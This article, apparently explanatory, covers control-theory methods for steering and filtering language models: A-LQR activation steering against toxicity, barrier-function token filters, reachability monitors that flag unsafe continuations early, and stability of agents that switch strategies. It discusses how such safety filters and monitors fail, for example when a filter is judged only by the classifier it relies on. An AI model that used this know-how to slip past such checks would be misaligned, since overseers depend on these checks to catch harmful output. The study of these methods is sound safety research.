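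Suppose two layers each multiply an error by 1.5, so that x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), where u(k) is the correction. An error that starts at 1 would reach 2.25 without correction. The cost is u(0)² + u(1)² + x(2)², and the gains are computed backwards from the last layer. P(2) = 1, so the second gain is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Then P(1) = 2.25 − 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, and the first gain is 1.5 × 1.125 / 2.125 = 0.79.

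In the forward pass, the first correction is −0.79, which leaves an error of 0.71. The second is −0.53, and the final error is 0.53. Together the two corrections use an energy of 0.91, which is less than a single correction would need to reach the same final error. A single correction would need 1.32 at the first layer and 2.96 at the last, because by then the error has grown.

The final error is not 0 because removing all of it would increase the energy penalty by more than it would reduce the error penalty. If the penalty on the final error is ten times as large, the controller reduces the error to 0.07 and uses an energy of 1.47. In the lecture slides *Linear quadratic regulator*, Lall shows that varying the relative penalties in this way traces out a curve of the best possible trade-offs between error and effort.

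LQR also saves energy when the layers would shrink the error by themselves. If each layer halves the error, the gains fall to 0.06 and 0.25, and the final error is 0.11 for an energy of 0.015. A rule that handled one layer at a time and kept the error at or below 0.11 throughout would need a correction of 0.39 at the first layer. This takes about ten times the energy, most of it to remove an error that the second layer would have halved anyway.

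The recursion works just as well when A differs from step to step, as it does in a transformer. For a nonlinear system, engineers can guess a sequence of inputs, linearise the system around the resulting path, solve the LQR problem, and repeat with the improved inputs. Lall warns that this procedure only sometimes converges, and only sometimes to the best solution.

### How Activation-LQR works

A-LQR treats the layers as time steps and the last token's activation as the state. For each layer, Skifstad and colleagues take the difference of means and record its length μ and its direction, the unit vector v. The setpoint for the feature strength at that layer is λμ, where λ is a single number the developer chooses for the whole model. Multiplying by μ adjusts for the different sizes of activations at different layers.

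In the earlier example with v = (0.6, −0.8), the difference had length 5, and the average feature strength was 2.4 for the benign texts and −2.6 for the toxic ones. A λ of 0.16 gives the setpoint of 0.8 used there. A λ of 1 gives a setpoint of 5, about twice the feature strength of a typical benign text. The same λ also has different effects on different concepts. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at once, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14 to 90 per cent and the share about church from 2 to 62 per cent.

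The next step is to approximate each layer by its Jacobian. Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobian at the average activation of the texts with the desired property, and set B = I because the controller may add any vector. They then run the backward recursion once and keep the gains for all later texts. Whenever the model produces a token, the controller measures the error α = λμ − v·z at each layer, where z is the activation, and adds

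u = αKv

after that layer.

The correction usually doesn't point along v. The controller measures the error before the layer and adds the correction after it, so the correction has to account for how the layer transforms the error. In the same example, the activation (2, 3) falls short of the setpoint of 0.8 by 2v = (1.2, −1.6). If the layer's Jacobian is [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]], the layer turns this error into (0.4, −1.6). If this is the last layer and the terminal and input costs are equal, the gain is half the Jacobian, so the controller adds (0.2, −0.8).

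For a given feature, K and v stay fixed while the model is in use, so their product is one fixed vector per layer. A-LQR adds this vector with a strength proportional to the measured error. The optimal control calculation determines the vectors. The resulting control is only approximately optimal for the real model, because the recursion assumes a target path fixed in advance, whereas A-LQR sets a new target from the current activation at every layer.

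Skifstad and colleagues store the full gain matrices, which add about 2 gigabytes to the 9.6 that Llama-3-8B occupies. Storing only the products would take a tiny fraction of those 2 gigabytes. Steering also slowed the model from 47 to 34 tokens per second. A simpler controller without gain matrices was about as slow, so the matrices can't be the main cause of the slowdown.

Jacobians become harder to compute as systems grow. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, consider a video model whose activation has about 88 million entries, so one full Jacobian would take over 30 petabytes to store. They find the main directions in which activations differ between paired prompts, such as a violent and a harmless version of the same scene, and run LQR only within the space these directions span. Their method produced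 fewer unsafe videos than earlier methods while preserving visual quality. But its linear model leaves out everything outside that space, so the method depends on the paired prompts covering the feature well. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies the approach to models that control robots.

### How nearly linear the layers are

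Any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, but reusing the same gains for every text also requires the slope to be similar at all the activations the model produces. The function x², for example, has a slope of 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, so a gain computed at the first point would be wrong at the second.

Skifstad and colleagues tested this by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each from a different text. Every Jacobian strongly amplified only a few directions. They scored how similar these directions were between two Jacobians, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same directions with the same relative strengths). For texts about different concepts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones. Even for texts about the same concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers. Other small models gave similar results.

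A high score does not by itself show that one set of gains suits both texts, because the score compares only the directions in which the Jacobians produce output. For example, a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) and ignores the second entry scores 1 against a matrix that sends (0, 1) to (1, 0) and ignores the first, although the two respond to different inputs. A matrix and its negative also score 1, but a controller designed for one would push the wrong way in the other. Such a complete reversal is unlikely in a transformer, since each block adds its result to its input.

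A more direct test is to use the linear approximation for control and measure the error. Skifstad and colleagues linearised a model around the activations for one text, then used an LQR controller to steer the activations for another text towards those of the first. This worked even when the target came from computer code and the input was in Japanese, and with adversarial prompts. The linear approximation was less accurate in these cases, but tracking remained stable.

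Feedback can compensate for part of the inaccuracy. If both layers in the two-layer example multiply errors by 1.8 instead of 1.5, the gains designed for 1.5 leave a final error of 1.06. That is twice the planned error, but a third of the 3.24 that would remain without control.

A linear approximation can fail for large pushes. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activations as lying in separate regions, or basins, such as one for English and another for Chinese. Adding the difference between the average English and average Chinese activations at layer 16 often makes the model continue in Chinese. The paper proposes choosing the strength separately for each text so that the activation lands inside the intended basin. In a linear system, doubling a push doubles its effect, so no single Jacobian can describe a model that corrects small pushes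 but switches language after a larger one.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with several earlier steering methods and with their own baseline, setpoint-PID (S-PID). S-PID measures the same error as A-LQR while the model runs, but corrects it with an ordinary PID rule and needs no Jacobians. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated toxic, and their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent writing.

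| Model | Toxic: unsteered | Toxic: S-PID | Toxic: A-LQR | Perplexity: unsteered | Perplexity: S-PID | Perplexity: A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.89 | 191.95 | 11.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 8.95 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 8.96 | 375.94 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 8.32 | 8.77 | 9.91 |
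| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.30 | 8.17 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.61 | 8.86 | 8.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 7.65 | 6.66 | 7.89 |

A-LQR left the least toxicity on almost every model and hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but in the table it ranges from 5-fold on Llama-3.1-70B to 110-fold on Llama-3.2-1B. The reductions were smallest on the two largest models, though Skifstad and colleagues tested those less thoroughly. The steering vectors also reduced toxicity on prompts from a different dataset, from 7.18 to 0.24 per cent on Llama-3-8B.

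Perplexity has to be read together with a measure of repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. On Llama-3.1-70B, S-PID reduced perplexity, but the share of distinct word pairs in the text also fell, from 77 to 61 per cent. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the share of distinct pairs rose to 84 per cent while perplexity rose to 376, which suggests the text was close to random words.

The strongest evidence for optimal control comes from Llama-3.2-1B, where both controllers reduced toxicity to 0.04 per cent but only A-LQR kept the text fluent. On Qwen-2.5-32B the two performed almost equally. The benefit of measuring the error while the model runs also varied by model. On Llama-3-8B, PID Steering, which uses precomputed vectors, left 0.70 per cent of texts toxic, and S-PID left 0.66 per cent. The difference was much larger on Qwen-2.5-14B, where PID Steering left 3.52 per cent toxic and S-PID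 left 0.60 per cent.

In a separate test with highly toxic prompts, Skifstad and colleagues varied λ. S-PID removed more toxicity than A-LQR at small values, but its output became incoherent on most models at a λ of 2 or above. They conclude that A-LQR is better for extreme setpoints. However, the two controllers push with different strengths at the same λ, so comparing them at similar levels of toxicity is fairer. On Gemma-2-2B, S-PID with a λ of 1.5 left 0.4 per cent of texts toxic, with 58 per cent of word pairs distinct. A-LQR with a λ of 2.5 left 1.0 per cent toxic, with 56 per cent distinct, so it had no advantage there. On Qwen-2.5-14B, both controllers removed all the toxicity at these settings, but A-LQR kept more variety, with 76 per cent of word pairs distinct compared with 67 per cent for S-PID.

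TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions. Two language models judged what percentage of answers were true and what percentage were informative, and the score is the product of the two percentages. A-LQR raised the score of Qwen-2.5-32B from 55.3 to 84.7, but its MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4 per cent. S-PID raised the TruthfulQA score to 78.5, and MMLU fell only to 79.2 per cent. On Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR raised the TruthfulQA score from 53.2 to 76.3 and MMLU fell by 7 points, while an earlier method, ODESteer, reached 71.6 and lost less than 1 point on MMLU. Llama-3-8B improved from 46.2 to 63.6 on TruthfulQA without any loss on MMLU.

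These gains may not reflect truthfulness in general. Skifstad and colleagues built the direction by pairing questions from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version with true and false answers, then tested it on the open-ended version. The two versions contain the same questions, so the direction may partly capture how true and false answers to those particular questions differ. The fall in MMLU scores fits this concern, because a model that simply became more sceptical could do better on questions about misconceptions but worse on ordinary questions where the obvious answer is right.

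### What the error bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the activations can stray from a nominal path, which is the sequence of activations around which they linearise. With a single state variable, the bound for one layer reduces to

next deviation ≤ c × deviation + (L/2) × deviation² + ε

c is the size of A − K, the factor by which the controlled linear model multiplies the deviation. L limits how quickly the layer's slope changes, so the second term covers the error of the linear approximation. The last term, ε, arises because the nominal path consists of average activations, and a layer does not map its average input exactly to its average output.

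Suppose that c is 0.5, L is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. Starting from a deviation of 1, the bound falls to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.37 over three layers and levels off at 0.21. Starting from 6, it rises to 6.7 and keeps growing, because the squared term outweighs the controller's correction. The bound levels off only for starting deviations below about 4.8, so it gives no useful assurance about texts far from the nominal path.

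L cannot be read directly from a transformer, so Skifstad and colleagues estimated it from the largest value they observed in sampled runs. The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. The estimated bound might fail for an unusual text, which could have a larger L than any in the sample.

The controller in the theorem also differs from A-LQR, the one used in the steering experiments. The theorem assumes feedback on the whole deviation from the nominal path, which the test runs also used. A-LQR, like capping, responds only to the part along v. To turn the result into a bound on feature strength, the proof also assumes that the nominal path is already at the setpoint. In the example with a benign average of 2.4 and a difference of length 5, this holds only if λ is 0.48.

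Where the assumptions hold, the bound limits the difference between the feature strength and its setpoint. The proof uses only the fact that v has length 1, so it would also work for a direction chosen at random. Whether v represents truthfulness depends entirely on the texts used to compute it and on tests of the model's behavior, so a tighter bound would not make v a better measure of truthfulness.

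### Robustness to errors in the model

An optimal controller is optimal only for the equations its designer used, and these are never exactly right. Engineers therefore ask how wrong the equations can be before the feedback loop becomes unstable. One common measure is the gain margin, the range of factors by which the strength of the correction can be multiplied without making the loop unstable.

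LQR does well by this measure if the controller can observe the whole state. In continuous time, an LQR loop stays stable if every correction has more than half its intended strength, with no upper limit. In discrete time there is an upper limit, because too strong a correction overshoots. For the system x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), with equal weights on error and input over an infinite horizon, the LQR gain is 1.09, and the loop is stable if the true strength is between 0.46 and 2.3 times the intended one.

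In many applications, sensors measure only part of the state, and with noise. The standard design then combines LQR with a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state from the measurements so far. Engineers call the combination linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. Both parts are optimal, and so is the combination if the model is correct. However, Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins, so even a small error in the model can make the system unstable.

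Doyle proved this with a system of two state variables, in which the sensor measures one variable and the input acts on the other. When the regulator and the filter both have gains of 10, the loop can be stable only if the actuator's strength is between 92 and 101 per cent of what the designer assumed. With gains of 100, the range narrows to between 99.02 and 100.01 per cent, and higher gains can make it arbitrarily narrow. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the regulator with a gain of 10 would be stable at any strength above 20 per cent of the assumed value. The filter uses the model to infer the variable it can't measure, so a small error in the model makes the estimate wrong, and the regulator responds strongly to that wrong estimate.

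The uncontrolled system in Doyle's example is unstable, but *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that stable systems can have poor margins too. The problem also arises in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports that LQG controllers designed for an alignment system at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had unacceptable margins. Every one that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had poor margins, so the designers had to build an explicit limit into the optimisation.

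Doyle's result does not mean that every LQG controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that such a controller still stabilises the true system if the model error is small enough, and that the extra cost then grows only with the square of the error. How small the error must be depends on the system, so no margin holds for all systems, and Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), Doyle's result prompted much research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins.

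A-LQR doesn't use a Kalman filter, because the program that runs the model can read every activation exactly. Doyle's counterexample therefore doesn't apply directly, but LQR's good stability margins don't carry over either. Those margins assume a linear system with feedback on the whole state. A-LQR feeds back only one number per layer, and the model is nonlinear, with Jacobians that are only roughly the same from one text to another.

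With so few layers, incoherent text is also a greater practical danger than error that grows without limit. When Skifstad and colleagues increased the weight on error in the cost function, which makes the corrections stronger, toxicity fell further but the text soon became incoherent. Multiplying all the corrections by factors such as 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 and 2, with the setpoint unchanged, would show how much error in correction strength a particular model tolerates.

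Doyle's result would apply more closely to a controller that had to infer something hidden, such as what a user is trying to achieve over several turns of conversation. Even with a good estimator and a good rule for acting on the true state, combining the two could produce an unstable system.

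## Stability and staying inside a safe set

Doyle's counterexample concerns stability, which has an exact meaning in control theory. A resting point is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if small deviations from it stay small, meaning that for any limit, however tight, every run that starts close enough to the resting point stays within that limit forever. It is asymptotically stable if small deviations also die out. Under the rule x(k+1) = −x(k), a state of 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, so 0 is stable but not asymptotically stable. Under x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), the deviation halves at each step, so 0 is asymptotically stable.

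### Lyapunov functions

In a linear system, 0 is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has an absolute value below 1. For nonlinear systems, engineers often use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a function V of the state that is 0 at the resting point, positive at every other state nearby, and never increases as the system runs. If they find one, the resting point is stable. If V also falls at every step until the state reaches the resting point, the resting point is asymptotically stable. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction in the same way, so we know without calculating its path that it will end up at the bottom.

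For the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5x(k)³, the function V = x² gives the whole safe range of starting states without simulation. Each step multiplies V by (0.5 + 0.5x²)², which is below 1 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so every start in that range leads to 0. For example, the state moves from 0.8 to 0.66, 0.47 and 0.29, but from 1.2 it moves to 1.46, 2.30 and 7.24.

Real systems also face disturbances. A system is input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting state fades and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation, which shrinks as the disturbance shrinks. For example, the state of x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k) ends up no further from 0 than about twice the largest disturbance d. If the disturbance dies out, so does the deviation. So if the first in a chain of such systems settles, and each system's deviation is the only disturbance to the next, the rest settle too.

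### Attention draws tokens together

The best-developed stability theorem about transformers relies on such a chain. In a simplified transformer, each layer adds to a token's vector a weighted average of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, then rescales the result to length 1. Control engineers study similar rules, called consensus algorithms, in which robots or sensors repeatedly average their values until they agree.

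Suppose two tokens start with vectors at right angles, and the second gives equal weight to itself and the first. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its vector doesn't move. The angle between the vectors falls from 90 degrees to 72, 56 and 43 over three layers, and eventually shrinks by about a quarter per layer. The angle is a Lyapunov function for this system. The vectors fail to converge only if they start in exactly opposite directions.

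In the general result that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe, the first token evolves independently, and each later token is disturbed only by those before it. Input-to-state stability then extends the agreement from earlier tokens to later ones. In the simplest case, the matrix that transforms the averaged vectors is the identity, and from almost every start all tokens converge to the first token's starting position. If attention has a single head (one set of averaging weights) and the matrix is fixed and symmetric, they converge to its principal eigenvector or the opposite direction. If the matrix changes from layer to layer, the tokens form a cluster that follows the eigenvector as it changes.

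The theorem describes what happens as depth goes to infinity. To test it, researchers took two small, old models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, and repeatedly fed the vectors from the last layer back into the first. They used 100 prompts of 200 random tokens each. The vectors converged with both trained and random weights. The theorem leaves out the small neural networks that follow each attention step, but the vectors converged with or without them.

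Rodríguez Abella and colleagues then passed the opening sentence of their article, about the impact of deep neural networks, through GPT-2 XL repeatedly. After one pass, the decoded output was ungrammatical but still contained phrases such as "simplest forms and sizes". After two passes, it was mostly "the", "good", "a" and commas. After four passes, it was "TheTheThe" almost to the end, and after ten it was the same.

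The looped model is stable but useless. Nosrati and colleagues expect the analysis of controllability, observability and stability in state-space language models to ensure "bounded, reliable outputs", but boundedness is easy to achieve. Rescaling every vector to length 1 keeps the activations bounded whatever the model writes. Some researchers call a network "stable" if small changes to its input, such as noise, barely change its output. A model that answers every prompt with "The" is perfectly stable in this sense. Stability also doesn't guarantee alignment, because a resting point can be stable whether the text it produces is harmless or harmful.

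Ordinary models stop long before they reach this limit. GPT-2 XL was trained to produce its output after one pass through its 48 layers, while four passes amount to 192 layers. It computes that output while the tokens still differ. Even in the simplified models, tokens can form several clusters that last for some time before merging. A model trained to run its layers twice, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, might also behave differently from one that researchers loop without retraining.

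Some designers treat consensus as a fault that a controller should correct. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues mention PIDformer, an architecture with PID controllers inside its transformer blocks. The controllers keep the tokens from converging and make the model more robust to changes in its input.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

Developers want a model to write widely varied text while avoiding certain kinds, and they rarely want its activations or text to settle at one point. Control theory describes this aim with a safe set, a region of states that the system must never leave. Engineers usually define the region with a function h that is 0 or more inside it and negative outside. For a car approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus one metre.

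A control barrier function is a function h for which, at every safe state, some allowed input satisfies

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(k))

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.2 and h is now 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.4, the one after that at least 0.32, and so on. The lower limit shrinks but never becomes negative, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. With γ = 1, the state may go straight to the boundary in one step. With γ = 0, h may never fall at all. A Lyapunov function draws the state towards one point, whereas a barrier function only limits how fast it may approach the boundary.

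Suppose the system x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) must never exceed 1, so that h = 1 − x, and take γ = 0.5. At x = 0.9, h is 0.1, so the next h must be at least 0.05 and the next state at most 0.95. Without any input the state would rise to 0.99, so the input must be −0.04 or lower. At x = 0.5, the next state may be at most 0.75. Without any input the state would rise only to 0.55, so no correction is necessary.

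A safety filter applies this test to each action another controller proposes and changes the action only as much as needed to pass. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes using such filters to check a language model's commands before they reach a machine's actuators. The boundary can then be a physical quantity that a sensor measures, such as distance, but a filter for text needs a substitute for the sensor.

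### A filter that blocks tokens

In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) define the safe set as the texts that a sentiment classifier rates as positive. Their h is the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". At each step, the program goes through the possible next tokens, starting with the most probable, and calculates h for the text with each token added. Tokens that violate the barrier condition get a probability of 0. Once 30 tokens have satisfied the condition, the program rescales their probabilities and samples the next token from them. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest is the smallest change to the model's probabilities that satisfies the condition.

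They tested the filter with Llama 3 8B on 50 openings from Reddit posts, each five tokens long. They chose positive-sounding openings that the unfiltered model had continued in a way the classifier rated as not positive. Another language model then scored the results for positivity and naturalness. The table uses γ as defined above, which is 1 minus the paper's γ.

| Filter | Positivity | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text | Seconds per token |
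|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| γ = 1 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 299 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.6 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 335 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| γ = 0 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

Every filter made the texts more positive but somewhat less natural. With γ = 1, the filter is a simple blocklist that rejects any token that would make the text non-positive. It scored about as well as the settings from 0.4 to 0.8, so limiting how quickly the text approached the boundary added little here. These results give little support for the intermediate γ that Miyaoka and Inoue recommend.

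With γ = 0, the barrier condition required each token to leave the text at least as positive as before. One continuation of "I agree with you on" met this condition at every step, but it ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely" and "#fun", and few readers would call it a good answer.

The classifier also learned from complete texts, whereas the filter applies it to fragments. It would probably block a sentence that begins "You are clumsy, but", even if the ending were kind. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that generates three tokens at a time and tests only the result. With two candidate sequences per step, none of its texts were non-positive, compared with 30 per cent for an earlier method that picks the best candidate even if all are bad. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts.

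The guarantee also holds only if there is at least one acceptable token at every step. The theory assumes this, but no one has proved it for Llama 3 and this classifier. At the strictest setting, the program had to reject about 10,500 tokens to complete a text of at most 30 tokens.

### Barriers among the activations

Other designs define the boundary on the model's activations instead of its texts. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains safety classifiers on activations and uses the barrier condition to calculate corrections during generation. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) assumes that models represent concepts linearly, which suggests a flat boundary between wanted and unwanted meanings. With a flat boundary, it is easy to calculate the smallest correction that brings an activation back to it, and activation capping uses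 the same formula. The workshop version describes the method as lightweight and applies it to toxicity and negativity. The method's guarantee holds only "in-probability", so some runs may still enter the unwanted region.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) studies a continuous-time model of a transformer in which the controller can choose the vector of one extra token placed before the prompt. It proves that any function meeting mild assumptions is then a barrier function, so this single input is enough to keep a toxicity classifier from labelling the text toxic. But a poor classifier can meet the same assumptions as a good one, so the result is not evidence that the classifier recognises toxicity.

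An ordinary barrier function also allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary. With γ = 0.2, a score that starts at 0.5 may fall to 0.006 after 20 steps, where even a small classifier error could hide a violation. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that keeps the state at least a fixed distance from the boundary, and calculated how large a disturbance the filter can tolerate. Their proof requires the text to start with a compatible margin, as well as evidence that the input can move the activations in every necessary direction and that the classifier's score responds to those movements.

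### Points of no return

A state can be inside the safe set even when no allowed inputs can keep it there. In the example where x must stay below 1, suppose the actuator can only produce inputs between −0.05 and 0.05. From x = 0.6, the lowest possible values for the next two states are 0.61 and 0.621, and x passes 1 after 17 steps whatever the controller does. At x = 0.5, an input of −0.05 just holds the state in place. The controller can therefore keep x below 1 only if x starts at or below 0.5, and 1 − x is no longer a barrier function, because near x = 1 no allowed input satisfies the condition.

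Backward reachability finds such limits by working back from the failures. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure within a given time is unavoidable. Here it includes every state above 0.5 if that time is long enough. An ideal filter would do nothing until the state was about to enter the tube.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the idea to five open-weight models. Their state is the latest token's activation at layer 20, and failure means that a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets rates the text so far as offensive. They trained a small network to predict, from the current activation, the lowest safety score the text will reach from that token onward. If the scores at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the correct predictions are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and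 0.2. The first token already counts as dangerous because its prediction is negative, although the text so far is harmless. A second version predicts only the score of the finished text, 0.2 here, so it misses an insult in the middle.

Karnik and Bansal define the tube as above, but their network learns to predict what will happen if nobody intervenes and the model always picks the most probable token. Steering is useful because it can still prevent failure from states in this larger set. The latest activation also doesn't capture the full state, so the same activation can lead to harmless text in one case and offensive text in another.

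When monitoring Llama2-7b, the first version flagged 98 per cent of the unsafe answers but also 25 per cent of the safe ones. About 14 per cent of the model's answers on one test set were unsafe, so a thousand such answers would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. The alarms came early, after an average of about 7 to 12 tokens, depending on the model.

When the predicted score is too low, the steering method tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Karnik and Bansal tested the method on prompts that had led to unsafe answers. The table compares the first version with the better of two earlier methods on each model. Coherence is the similarity between the prompt and the answer, so a higher value suggests a more relevant answer.

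| Model | Safe answers: earlier method | Safe answers: reachability | Coherence: earlier method | Coherence: reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama2-7b | 48% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The improvement in safety is large, but the same classifier was used to train the network and evaluate the results. Steering made some answers safe by making them odd. For example, Llama2-7b continued a prompt beginning "Regardless of your current feelings, how would" with a description of sexual violence. The steered version produced a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

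### A learned boundary

In all these designs, a proof or a test shows that the system stays inside the set a classifier labels safe, so the guarantee is only as good as the classifier. This is the same problem as readout validity, but a filter makes it harder to notice.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 prompts in 100, and a classifier recognises 95 per cent of those answers without ever flagging a harmless one. If a filter discards everything the classifier flags, about one in 180 of the remaining answers is harmful. Any test that uses the same classifier will find no harmful answers, because the filter has already removed all the ones it can recognise.

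A filter that works token by token could do worse than one that discards the whole answer, because it continues the answer in different words and may still reach something harmful in wording the classifier accepts. Offensiveness is a particularly weak substitute for harm here, because polite instructions for making a poison contain nothing offensive. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their classifier doesn't cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks. Their method would work with other classifiers, but someone would have to build and test them.

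### The person in the loop

Even a better text classifier would not account for who reads the text. Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, who work on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems, argue that safety is a property of the feedback loop between human and AI, not of the AI's outputs alone. The same explanation of drug doses can help a nurse and endanger someone in a crisis, so a safe set defined only by the text will be wrong for one of them.

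The loop can also be unstable when neither side is. In an invented example, let a be how extreme a user's messages are and b how strongly the model encourages them:

a(k+1) = 0.6a(k) + 0.6b(k)

b(k+1) = 0.6b(k) + 0.6a(k)

Without encouragement from the model, the user's agitation would fall by 40 per cent a turn. The model's encouragement would fall just as fast if the user's messages were neutral. But when each responds to the other, starting from a = b = 1, both grow by 20 per cent a turn. Testing the model on fixed messages would not reveal this growth, and the replayed conversations in the activation-capping study had the same limitation. If the model's response to the user is reduced from 0.6 to 0.2, both agitation and encouragement eventually die out, so a developer can stabilise the loop without controlling the user.

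To define a safe set for the whole loop, an engineer would include the person's beliefs and circumstances in the state and treat the person's replies as inputs the controller doesn't choose. A state would be outside the safe set if, whatever the AI did, some plausible reply could lead to harm. The set therefore depends on which replies count as plausible. Counting every possible reply would rule out almost every conversation, because someone could misuse even a recipe, while assuming that users always act sensibly would miss the people most at risk. The controller also has to infer the person's state from a few lines of text.

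### Switching between stable modes

A system can also become unstable when it switches between controllers that each work well alone. Suppose a state has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and the system has two modes. The first mode sets x₁ to 2x₂ and x₂ to 0. The second sets x₂ to 2x₁ and x₁ to 0. Either mode, used alone, brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the system starts at (0, 1) and alternates between them, beginning with the first, it goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on. The nonzero value doubles at every step because the system always switches one step before the current mode would have brought the state to (0, 0).

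A system that stayed in each mode for at least two steps would be safe. Engineers call this minimum stay a dwell time. To calculate it for systems that settle gradually, they give each mode its own Lyapunov function. Suppose the function's value shrinks at a rate g within a mode, and switching to the other mode's function can multiply the value by up to ν. The value falls overall if the average time between switches is longer than ln(ν)/g.

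*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies this to AI agents that help run a physical system. It describes five levels of agency, based on what the agent may change while it operates. At the lowest level, the agent follows a fixed rule. Higher levels let it adjust its parameters, choose between tools or strategies, rearrange its own workflow, and finally revise its goals. Switching becomes a concern once an agent can choose between strategies, because an agent that always picks the strategy that looks best at the moment may switch too often.

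Fast parameter changes and delays from reasoning or tool calls both reduce the effective rate g, so the agent must switch less often. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, g is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, which gives a minimum average of 1.30 seconds between switches. In the simulated runs, the limit was between about 1.2 and 1.35 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds subtracts 0.25 from g and raises the theoretical minimum to about 2.2 seconds. With a delay of more than about 0.24 seconds, g is no longer positive, and the theorem can't certify any rate of switching.

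They call the sum of these effects a stability budget. In one run, the agent adapted slowly, switched every 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. This left a surplus of 0.217, and the system settled. In another, it adapted fast, switched every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds. This left a deficit of 4.66, and the system diverged. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the budget is a reliable early warning of instability. Two such extreme cases are weak evidence for that, because the theorem shows only that a surplus is sufficient for stability, so a system with a small deficit might still be stable.

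An agent can enforce a dwell time through hysteresis, which many thermostats also use. The agent switches to the first strategy only when a score rises above 1, and back to the second only when the score falls below −1. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per second, switches are at least 4 seconds apart. The agent can follow this rule without understanding stability, but someone has to know how fast the score can change.

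The simulated system was linear, with two state variables, and contained no language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary constants may be hard to estimate for a language model. When several agents share a system, each may control only part of the budget, so no single agent can check the total.

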